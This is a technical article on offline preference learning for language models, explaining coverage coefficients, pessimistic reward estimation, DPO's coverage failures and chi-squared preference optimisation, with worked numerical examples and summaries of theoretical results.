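# Pessimism and uncertainty penalties in offline preference learning: what they guarantee under poor coverage, and for whom

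## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and what it means for the data to cover a policy

Offline preference learning trains a language model on a fixed dataset of human judgements, with no new labels added during training. The judgements are people's choices between pairs of responses, and training makes the model produce more of what they liked. This is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

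Training on a fixed dataset tends to move the model towards responses that are rare in the data. Such a response can get a high score by accident, and a procedure that maximises the score will then choose it. A family of methods known as pessimism lowers the estimated value of responses where the data are thin. What these methods can guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour in question, so coverage needs an exact definition.

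### From comparisons to a reward, and from the reward to a policy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) set out the standard version of the problem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Each record in the dataset contains a prompt, two responses and one label. The reference policy is typically the model after supervised training on example answers, and preference training usually starts from it.

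To get from labels to a score, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would change no prediction. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) state formally in *The Importance of Online Data* that comparisons can at best determine the reward up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The model also assumes that a single reward function is behind all the labels, which becomes a problem when annotators disagree.

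Maximum-likelihood fitting then picks, from a class of candidate reward functions (in practice a neural network), the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. It maximises the sum, over all records, of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If one response beat another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fit puts their rewards about 1 apart. Small samples can produce much more extreme estimates. If the response won both of only two comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and only a limit on the candidate functions keeps the estimate finite.

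The last step trains a policy π to maximise the average of

r̂(x, a) − β log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

over the responses that π itself produces, where r̂ is the fitted reward. The average of that log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy, a measure of how far training has moved the model. The number β sets the price of moving. For a single prompt the best policy has a simple form: it multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales so that the total is 1.

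The KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards a response whose reward is overestimated, but it does not detect the error. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The third is poor, but the fitted reward scores it 2 higher than the others. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, the trained policy gives the poor response 28% of the time. This rises to 74% with β = 0.5 and more than 99% with β = 0.25.

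Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy π directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and uses β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] as the reward, so the KL penalty remains, but only implicitly.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked how well their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices. On comparisons like those in the training data, the scores of a model trained only on helpfulness matched the actual win rates very well. They then tested a pair of answers that researchers had written by hand to a question about how a US presidential election works. One answer admitted to not knowing, and the other was fluent, confident and subtly wrong. The reward models strongly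 favoured the wrong answer. These models had been trained only on text written by language models, and the researchers suspected that a human-written falsehood was unlike anything in the training data.

One odd example matters because training pulls policies away from the data, and a selection effect makes the problem worse. Suppose people would prefer each of ten unusual responses to the standard answer only 40% of the time, and four annotators compare each response with that answer. A given response wins at least three of its four comparisons with probability 18%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 86%. Winning three gives a response a fitted reward about 1.1 above the standard answer, although its true reward is about 0.4 below. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will settle on such an overrated response, even if the average error over all ten is small.

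The result is overoptimisation, in which further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could measure true quality at every stage. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. At a given distance from the starting point, adding a KL penalty raised the learned score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

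Bai and colleagues did something similar with real labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model while scoring them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early on but later diverged, with the second model's scores lower. They warn that the test can miss errors that both halves share. An earlier batch of their policies had learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The problem also occurs without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve for classical RLHF also fits DPO and its relatives when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

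### The coverage coefficient

All of this suggests measuring how much more often a policy gives each response than the reference policy did. Huang and colleagues use the average of that ratio over the policy's own responses:

C^π = average, under π, of π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)

For a policy that copies the reference, every ratio is 1 and so is the coefficient, which can go no lower. For a policy that always gives one response, it is simply 1 divided by that response's reference probability. The three-response prompt from above gives:

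| Response always given | Reference probability | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.45 | about 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.05 | 20 | 3.00 |

A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first and third responses has coefficient 0.5²/0.50 + 0.5²/0.05 = 5.5, of which the rare third response contributes 5. A large coefficient means the comparisons contain little information about what the policy does. The KL column rises far more slowly because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. This is why some methods replace or supplement the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence.

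The coefficient is useful because it converts errors on the data into errors under the new policy. Let ε be the average squared error of the fitted reward over the reference policy's responses, which fitting can control. Reweighting each error by the ratio and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average error under π is at most √(C^π · ε). Suppose the fitted reward is off by 0.1 on each of the two common responses and by 1 on the rare one. The root-mean-square error over the data is about 0.24, which looks small. A policy that always gives the rare response has an error of 1, close to the bound of 1.09. For a policy that always gives the first response, the bound is 0.34.

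Since ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, the error under π scales like √(C^π/n). If the coefficient C^π is ten times larger, reaching the same accuracy takes ten times as many comparisons.

The denominator of the ratio should be the probability under whichever model wrote the compared responses. In the textbook setting that model is π_ref, but people often reuse a dataset from another model, and coverage can then be much worse.

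### Covering one policy, or covering all of them

A learner that simply maximises the fitted reward could choose any available policy, depending on where the reward errors fall. A guarantee for this learner must therefore bound the error for every policy it might choose, so the bound depends on the largest coverage coefficient among them. This requirement is called all-policy coverage. In the three-response example, the largest coefficient is 20, even if the best response is the first one and the data cover it well.

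For text, this requirement cannot realistically be met. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a branching tree in which every path from the root counts as a separate policy. The largest coefficient is then at least the number of paths, however the data are collected. Text generation has the same structure, with a branch for each possible next word-piece (token). With just two options for each token, a passage of 53 tokens has about 9 quadrillion paths.

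Single-policy coverage, which the papers call single-policy concentrability, requires the data to cover only the policy the learner is compared with. This is a weaker requirement than all-policy coverage, which includes that policy and many others, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the coefficients of the others. In the example, the coefficient for competing with a policy that always gives the first response is 2 instead of 20, so the learner needs a tenth of the data.

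The comparison policy can also vary. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against the best policy they do cover. Huang and colleagues note that, because the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, a learner with such a guarantee can never end up much worse than the model it started from.

DPO needs stricter coverage. Song and colleagues prove that it guarantees nothing unless the largest ratio π/π_ref, not just the average, is bounded for every policy. In their counterexample, which also has three responses, the reference policy never gives the third. DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so a policy can nearly minimize it while putting slightly too little probability on the first two. The remaining probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

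### Pessimism, with two options

A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the best value under a cautious estimate, which lets it need only single-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie introduce the idea with a handful of options and no prompts, and two options are enough to see it work.

Suppose the first option has an estimated value of 0.50 from 400 observations, and the second has 0.70 from 4. A learner that picks the higher estimate chooses the second. If it first subtracts an uncertainty penalty of 1/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of observations, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.50. The scores become 0.45 and 0.20, so the learner chooses the first option instead.

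The guarantee holds if each cautious score is no higher than the true value. Let c be the chosen option and b any other option. The true value of c is at least its cautious score, which is at least the cautious score of b, because otherwise the learner would have chosen b. So the loss from choosing c instead of b is at most the true value of b minus the cautious score of b. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about any option other than b. If each estimate is also off by no more than its penalty, the loss is at most twice the penalty on b.

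The cautious learner chose the first option, so it can lose nothing against that one, but it might lose a good deal against the second. If values run from 0 to 1, the second option could truly be worth 1 and the first only 0.45, a loss of 0.55. The learner that trusted the raw estimates chose the second option and risks a loss of at most 0.35, which occurs if the first is worth 0.55 and the second 0.20. The cautious choice therefore has the larger worst-case loss here. Its benefit is that the loss stays small against anything the data describe well, but it can keep passing over a good option that few people have tried.

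To choose a policy in the same way, the learner computes a lower bound on each policy's value and picks the policy with the highest bound. Its loss against any comparison policy then scales like √(C/n), where C is the coefficient of that comparison policy alone. The hard part is finding a penalty that is both valid and computable for a neural network.

### How poor coverage gets in language models

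*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) puts the average density ratio between a policy in training and its starting point above exp(25), about 72 billion. This often-repeated figure comes from a chart that Bai and colleagues published in April 2022. The chart plots reward-model scores against the square root of the KL divergence, so the figure is presumably converted from a KL of 25. The conversion is sound, and if anything too low. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so C^π is never smaller than exp(KL). But those runs had almost no KL penalty, since Bai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 and thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

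Later measurements make the figure look small. In 2024 Song and colleagues used DPO, which does carry an implicit penalty, to train two small models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. The KL divergence was 44.9 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 68.95 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Even the smaller value implies a coefficient above 10¹⁹. Adding an explicit KL term, computed on fresh unlabelled responses, reduced the divergences to 27.07 and 48.98 and improved the win rates. Divergences this large don't require a big change at any single token. Over 53 tokens, 44.9 is about 0.85 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of 2.3, and these ratios multiply along the text.

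Coverage is even worse when the data come from another model. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models, one of which would have generated the other's training responses. They concluded that learning the optimal policy from a pre-collected dataset is unlikely, and turned to methods that keep collecting new labels.

That may overstate the problem, because the density ratio ignores generalisation. A reward model can score a response correctly even if nobody sampled it, provided the model has learned from similar ones. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients that count only the features of a response on which the reward depends, and these can stay finite when the density ratio is infinite. It is hard to say how much this helps with real language models, since nobody knows which features a large reward model relies on far from its training data.

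A recent result approaches the question from the other side. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move, given M comparisons. In their simplified model every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Whatever the method, the gain in true reward is then at most

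s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Past the point where K reaches log(1 + 2pM), extra movement can't raise this ceiling. Even with p = 1, a dataset of 300,000 comparisons reaches that point at a KL of about 13. To make use of a KL of 25 one would need some 36 billion comparisons.

Their experiments fit the predicted slow growth with data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 sampled responses. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, the best true reward followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain, but M and its square root fitted far worse. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and nobody has yet run the test with human labels.

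The two lines of theory roughly agree on the limit. A guarantee that behaves like √(C/n) is informative only when the coefficient C is well below the number of comparisons n. With a coefficient of exp(25) and 300,000 comparisons, the square root is about 490, while rewards differ by a few units at most. Unless generalisation helps, a pessimistic method trained on that much data can be guaranteed to compete only with policies whose coefficient is far below 300,000, which means a KL divergence from the reference of less than 12.6.

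## Pessimistic maximum-likelihood reward estimates

A pessimistic learner needs an uncertainty penalty that is valid and computable. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) supplied one for human comparisons, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood, finds all the rewards that the data cannot rule out, and evaluates each policy under the least favourable of them.

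### The algorithm, step by step

The features of a response a to a prompt x are a list of d numbers, φ(x, a). In a language model, they could be the activations just before the final layer, which summarise the prompt and the response. The reward is θ·φ(x, a), the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in θ. The features stay fixed, so learning the reward means learning the d weights.

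Each comparison between responses a and b gives a feature difference, u = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a wins are θ·u, so the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ come from a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences.

To measure what the comparisons covered, let Σ be the average of uuᵀ over all n comparisons. For any direction w, wᵀΣw is the average squared feature difference along w. If it is near zero, the compared responses hardly differed along w, so the labels carry almost no information about the reward's weight in that direction.

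The confidence set contains every θ for which

√[(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)] ≤ f

This is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot, and long in the others. The small number λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps it from becoming infinitely long. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true weights lie inside with probability at least 1 − δ when the radius is

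f = C · √[κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²]

where C is a universal constant, B is a known limit on the length of θ, and κ grows with the largest reward gap the model allows. If λ falls in proportion to 1/n, the radius shrinks like 1/√n.

Now take any policy π and let m(π) be the average features of its responses. Its cautious value is the lowest value of θ·(m(π) − v) over the confidence set, where v is a reference vector that can be zero for the moment. The minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form:

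L(π) = θ̂·(m(π) − v) − f · width(m(π) − v)

with width(w) = √[wᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹w]. The subtracted term is the uncertainty penalty. The learner picks the policy with the highest L.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy then falls short of the best policy π* by at most

2f · width(m(π*) − v)

The same bound holds against any other comparison policy, with its average features in place of those of π*. The width replaces the square root of the coverage coefficient used with density ratios. Because the width depends only on features, it can be small even for a response that nobody sampled.

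Annotators often rank several responses at once, and the method also works with these rankings. A developer can split a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its early assistant InstructGPT, or fit the probability of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove a policy guarantee for both approaches. Fitting the whole ranking gives less noisy estimates in large samples, and in their simulations the advantage was greater with nine responses than with four.

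### Why only the comparison policy's coverage enters

Let c be the chosen policy, b any comparison policy, and V(π) the true value θ*·(m(π) − v), where θ* stands for the true weights. Then V(b) − V(c) is the sum of three gaps:

- V(b) − L(b), the amount by which the cautious score undervalues b;
- L(b) − L(c), the difference between the two cautious scores;
- L(c) − V(c), the amount by which the cautious score overvalues c.

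As in the choice between two options, L(b) − L(c) is at most zero because the learner chose c. L(c) − V(c) is also at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, because L(c) is the minimum over that set. The remaining term, V(b) − L(b), is the amount by which the learner undervalues b. The true and the least favourable weights both lie within f of the fitted ones, so this term is at most 2f · width(m(b) − v), which depends only on the coverage of b.

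The same split fails for a greedy learner, which maximises the fitted reward itself, because the overvaluation of c is hard to control. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that this is because the errors in the reward and the choice of policy come from the same labels.

### Comparisons identify only differences

Without the reference vector v, the guarantee can be empty. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative. The labels can therefore determine the second weight but not the first, which adds the same amount to both rewards.

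With v = 0, uncertainty about this shared amount increases the penalty for both responses. At λ = 0.01 their widths are 10.05 and 10.00, and both grow without limit as λ goes to zero. Setting v to the second response's features, (1, 0), removes the shared part, leaving the first response with a width just under 1 and the second with a width of zero.

Subtracting a constant vector v can change a pessimistic learner's choice, because the penalty depends on v. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction leaves the induced policy unchanged, which is true of a greedy learner. Suppose f = 0.2 and the fitted reward puts the first response 0.1 ahead. With v = 0 the two penalties are almost equal, so the learner takes the first response, and its guarantee against that response is a loss of at most 4, which is too loose to be useful. With v = (1, 0) the first response scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and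 the second scores 0, so the learner stays with the second. The reference vector acts as a default that the learner abandons only on sufficient evidence. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

Xiong and colleagues apply the default to the KL-penalised objective that developers train on, setting v to the reference policy's average features. The reference policy's width is then exactly zero, as is the bound on the loss against it. So long as the confidence set holds, the trained policy can't do worse than the reference policy on this objective, however poor the coverage. Returning the reference policy unchanged would also satisfy that guarantee, and when data are very scarce the learner may do little more.

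They offer two ways to apply the penalty. The policy-level version penalises a policy's average features, as above. The response-level version subtracts f · width(φ(x, a) − v) from the fitted reward of each response and then optimises as usual. If a policy gives two responses equally often, and their features lie on opposite sides of v and equally far from it, their average is v. The policy-level penalty is then zero, because under a linear reward, overrating one response means underrating the other by the same amount. The response-level version still penalises both responses, so its guarantee is weaker. However, a developer can pass the reduced reward straight to standard reinforcement-learning code, whereas the policy-level penalty is hard to optimise for a large model.

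Fitting reward differences is sometimes worthwhile even when absolute scores are available. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare regression on numerical rewards with regression on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. They bound each method's error after subtracting the reference policy's average reward for each prompt, then convert that error into a bound on lost reward for either a greedy or a pessimistic policy. Taking differences cancels any effect a prompt has on all its scores equally, as when an easy question earns every answer a high mark. They construct a case where such effects make regression on raw scores fail, while the loss from regression on differences shrinks at roughly a 1/√N rate, where N is the number of scored responses. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because features can vary less within a prompt than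 across prompts, in which case differences give noisier estimates.

### A case where more data never helps the greedy learner

Zhu and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and four responses to show that the penalty can be necessary. The table below lists the responses' features, omitting one that is zero for all four. The true weights on the listed features are −1 and 0.1. The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B, one comparison of B with C, and none involving D, the best response.

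B is much worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins their only comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, and only the limit on the length of θ stops it. The table works the example through for n = 10,000, with the unlucky label, an accurate estimate of the second weight and, for illustration, a radius f of 2/√n:

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Cautious score |
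|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.00 | −0.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The greedy learner chooses A and loses one point of reward compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because they give information only about the second weight. Zhu and colleagues state that the greedy learner's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but a direct calculation gives the same bound for smaller samples. The expected loss settles at about 0.27 as n grows.

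The pessimistic learner's penalty on A and B stays at 2 as n grows, because only one comparison gives evidence about the first weight. The penalty on D and the bound on the learner's loss both shrink like 1/√n. Thousands of comparisons that didn't include D still reduce its penalty, because under a linear reward D's reward exceeds C's by as much as A's exceeds B's. Measured by the density ratio, D would have no coverage.

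In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the fitted weights approached the true ones when error was measured on the compared pairs. The greedy policy still performed poorly, while the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero.

### When a greedy learner is good enough

The example depends on an odd dataset, in which one pair is compared only once no matter how many labels annotators provide. If even a tenth of the comparisons were between B and C, the greedy learner would soon learn that B is bad. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse that more ordinary situation using RL-LOW, a method with no uncertainty penalty.

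For any two responses, RL-LOW writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of differences between responses that annotators did compare. It applies the same weights to the observed log-odds to estimate the reward gap. If several weightings work, it uses the one with the smallest Σ w²/N, where w is the weight on a compared pair and N is that pair's share of the data. It then picks the response that these estimates rank above all others.

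For large enough n, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(C·H)). The hardness H is the maximum, over inferior responses, of Σ w²/N divided by the squared gap between that response and the best one. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H across all problems. The loss falls exponentially rather than as 1/√n because the number of responses is finite, so the loss is exactly zero once the estimates are accurate enough to rank the best response first.

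Their result is consistent with the four-response example, where H is about n and so the bound never falls. H is that large because separating A from D relies entirely on the single comparison of B with C, which makes up 1/n of the data. If a tenth of the comparisons are between B and C, H stays at about 111, and the hard part becomes telling C from D.

RL-LOW doesn't use a penalty, but it needs broader coverage. The differences between compared responses must be enough to construct the difference between any two responses to a prompt, and H takes into account the worst-covered alternative to the best response. Chen and Tan prove that if some difference can't be constructed, every algorithm must fail on some problem consistent with the data. This result also applies to pessimistic methods, but they still guarantee a small loss against the policies that the data do cover, and RL-LOW has no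 such guarantee. A developer who knows that every plausible response is well covered can skip the penalty, but nobody knows this for long text.

### Lower bounds for any offline learner

Zhu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can avoid depending on the comparison policy's coverage. They consider the class of problems in which the best policy has a width of at most Λ. With more than six features, Λ at least 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², every learner loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem in the class. The pessimistic bound has the same form if one treats κ as a constant.

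Their construction has many prompts, each with two good responses of nearly equal reward and a poorer third. Annotators compare each good response with the poor one, but one of the good responses appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. The learner has to decide whether this rarely seen response is slightly better or slightly worse than the other good one. With so few labels, the learner cannot detect reward gaps of up to about Λ√(d/n), and it will guess wrong on a sizable fraction of the prompts.

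In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for learners trained only on pairs sampled from the starting model. They measure error as the KL divergence between the ideal KL-regularised policy and the learned one. For large n, this error is at least of the order of e^R/n in the hardest case, where R bounds the gap between the ideal policy's log-probabilities and the starting model's. R rises with the range of the reward and falls as the KL coefficient β increases. At R = 10, the factor e^R is about 22,000.

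In their hard case, the starting model gives nearly all its probability to one response, while the ideal policy spreads its probability almost evenly. Most sampled pairs therefore contain the same response twice, and labels on those pairs provide no information. The bound applies to every estimator, including pessimistic ones, so an uncertainty penalty can't avoid it.

Collecting new labels during training can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that samples a fresh batch of pairs from the updated policy in each round. The first batch still has to be large enough to make up for the starting model's poor coverage, but every update makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters, the offline learner needs about e^R/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while the version with fresh batches needs about e^R ·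 log(1/ε). With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the multipliers on e^R are 10,000 and 4.6. These figures are for recovering the ideal policy itself, which is a stricter aim than earning nearly as much reward.

### What the guarantee assumes

The factor κ in the radius equals 2 + exp(G) + exp(−G), where G is the largest reward gap the model allows between two responses. (The published lemma has half this gap in the exponent, but its proof requires the full gap.) This factor comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When one response wins 99% of the time, a somewhat larger gap hardly changes the labels, so they contain little information about the gap's size. Raising G from 2 to 4 increases κ from 9.5 to 56.6, and the number of comparisons needed for the same bound rises about 35-fold.

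The proof applies this worst rate to every comparison, even those between nearly equal responses, so its bound is probably loose, sometimes extremely so. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem for a table of S prompts and A responses with rewards up to R. The constant there is exponential in R√(SA), which means exp(10) for ten prompts, ten responses and R = 1. No reward gap in that table comes near 10. The exponent is this large because the proof bounds each gap by the Euclidean length of the whole list of rewards.

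The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons, with G = 2, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, since the true value of C is unknown. Suppose also that the compared differences have average squared length 1 and spread evenly over 4,096 features, a plausible size for a language model's final layer, and that the comparison policy's average features lie at distance 1 from v. The guarantee then limits the loss to about 142, even though no loss can exceed 2. With 20 features, the limit is about 0.75. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the guarantee is informative only if something like this is true.

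Pessimistic maximum likelihood also needs a correct model of how people choose. Ji and colleagues study annotators who distort the reward, first for ratings on an absolute scale. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so a response worth 0.1 gets an average rating of 0.01. Squaring preserves the order of the responses but makes small rewards hard to tell from zero. When every response is equally well covered, pessimism is unnecessary and the size of the penalty makes no difference, but the loss can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. Halving the loss then takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with 4 times at the usual rate.

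Comparisons can be distorted too. Ji and colleagues added the same kind of distortion to the Bradley–Terry model and found that, with two responses to choose between, learning the better one took more comparisons than ratings unless the ratings were very noisy. They conclude that the standard theory favours comparisons largely because it assumes they are less biased. A confidence set doesn't correct the distortion, because as labels accumulate it shrinks around the distorted reward that annotators express.

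They also show that a pessimistic learner with an invalid penalty can suffer a constant loss however many ratings it gets. In their example, the data cover the best policy but not every response, and the learner sets its penalty from the variance of the ratings. The noise produces extreme ratings more often than the penalty allows for, so the learner can still rank a rarely rated response highest. Yes-or-no labels can't take extreme values, but any penalty based on a wrong model of the labels can fail too. The method of Zhu and colleagues, for example, assumes that all annotators share one vector of weights. If each group of people had a separate reward, each group would need its own confidence set.

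Real reward models raise a further difficulty because training changes their features as well as their final weights. Zhu and colleagues extend the estimation bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but this adds a term proportional to the reward's curvature that doesn't vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. They also concede that nobody can run the algorithm directly on a neural network. They suggest several substitutes, including the KL penalty that developers already use, which they argue keeps the policy within the data's coverage. This is a looser kind of caution because the KL penalty doesn't depend on how well the comparisons determine the reward. Reward-model ensembles are a more practical substitute for the confidence set and use the spread among a few trained models. χPO drops the set and builds caution into the policy's training loss, which yields a guarantee for general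 classes of policies.

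## Chi-squared preference optimisation: the objective, the algorithm and the guarantee

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues first released in 2024. It changes one line of DPO's loss, and under a few assumptions its guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy.

### A penalty that measures coverage

Write z for the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

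D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · average, under π_ref, of (z − 1)²

Expanding the square gives z² − 2z + 1. The average of z under the reference policy is 1, because the probabilities in π sum to 1. The average of z² under the reference policy equals the average of z under π, which is the coverage coefficient. The divergence is therefore ½(C^π − 1), or

C^π = 1 + 2D_χ²(π‖π_ref)

So a chi-squared term penalises the policy directly for poor coverage. For the earlier prompt, where the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.5 for a policy that always gives the first response and 9.5 for one that always gives the third.

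Comparisons determine only reward differences, so Huang and colleagues restate the link between coverage and reward error in terms of differences. Let e be the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gap between two responses from the reference policy. If one of the two comes from π instead, the average error in the gap is at most √(C^π) · e, up to a constant factor.

The KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose a policy gives 5% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only 0.49, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,500. If the fitted reward is 2 too high on that response and correct elsewhere, the root-mean-square reward error is 0.002 under the reference policy. The average error under the new policy is 0.1, 50 times larger.

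### From DPO to χPO

A developer could fit a reward model in the usual way and then train a policy to maximise the reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. χPO avoids the separate reward model as DPO does, by expressing the reward in terms of the policy that maximises the objective.

Many penalties are the average, under the reference policy, of f(z) for some convex function f. If the best policy gives every response some probability, it satisfies

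r(x, a) = β f′(z) + a constant for each prompt

where f′ is the slope of f. For the KL divergence f(z) is z log z, whose slope is log z + 1, and this gives DPO's implicit reward.

For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) is ½(z − 1)², with slope z − 1. The equation can fail here because the slope falls only to −1 as z reaches zero, so the best policy can drop a response altogether despite the penalty. In the three-response prompt, suppose again that the fitted reward puts the rare third response 2 ahead of the others. Once β is 0.1 or less, the best policy gives the other two responses a probability of exactly zero. It would still do so if their rewards were even lower, so their rewards can't be recovered from the policy.

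Adding a KL penalty solves this, because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero and every response keeps some probability. The combined penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z. Its slope is

φ(z) = z + log z

which Huang and colleagues call the link function. Putting βφ(z) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives χPO. It chooses the policy that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

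log σ(clip[βφ(z₊) − βφ(z₋)])

where z₊ is the ratio for the winning response and z₋ the ratio for the losing one. If true rewards run from 0 to R_max, the clip keeps the difference between −2R_max and 2R_max. DPO's loss has log z in place of φ(z) and no clip.

Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ in (0, 1], so the KL part can have very little weight.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) states that, in general, this trick requires the slope of f to go to minus infinity as z approaches zero. The paper also recommends that f have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. This is meant to counter DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of responses in the dataset, even the preferred ones. Huang and colleagues' f meets the slope requirement but not this recommendation, because its minimum is at about 0.57.

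### How far the ideal policy can move

With unlimited data, χPO should reach the policy that maximises the true reward minus the combined penalty. That policy can raise the probability of a response only so far. On any prompt, at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, so its φ is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so φ is at most 1 + R_max/β for every other response. Since φ(z) is at least z when z is 1 or more, no ratio can exceed

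1 + R_max/β

Under a KL penalty alone, the same argument shows that the policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, a common setting for DPO, the limit is 21 for χPO and 485 million for KL alone. Both penalties let the policy reduce a response's probability by a factor of order exp(R_max/β), so χPO can still nearly eliminate bad responses.

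The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the poor third response when the fitted reward wrongly puts it 2 ahead:

| β | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 17% |
| 0.25 | more than 99% | 32% |
| 0.1 | more than 99% | 80% |

Using the same β for DPO and χPO favours χPO here, because its penalty is the full KL penalty plus another term. A developer could raise β for DPO, but that would also slow its shift towards good responses that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which no β works well for DPO.

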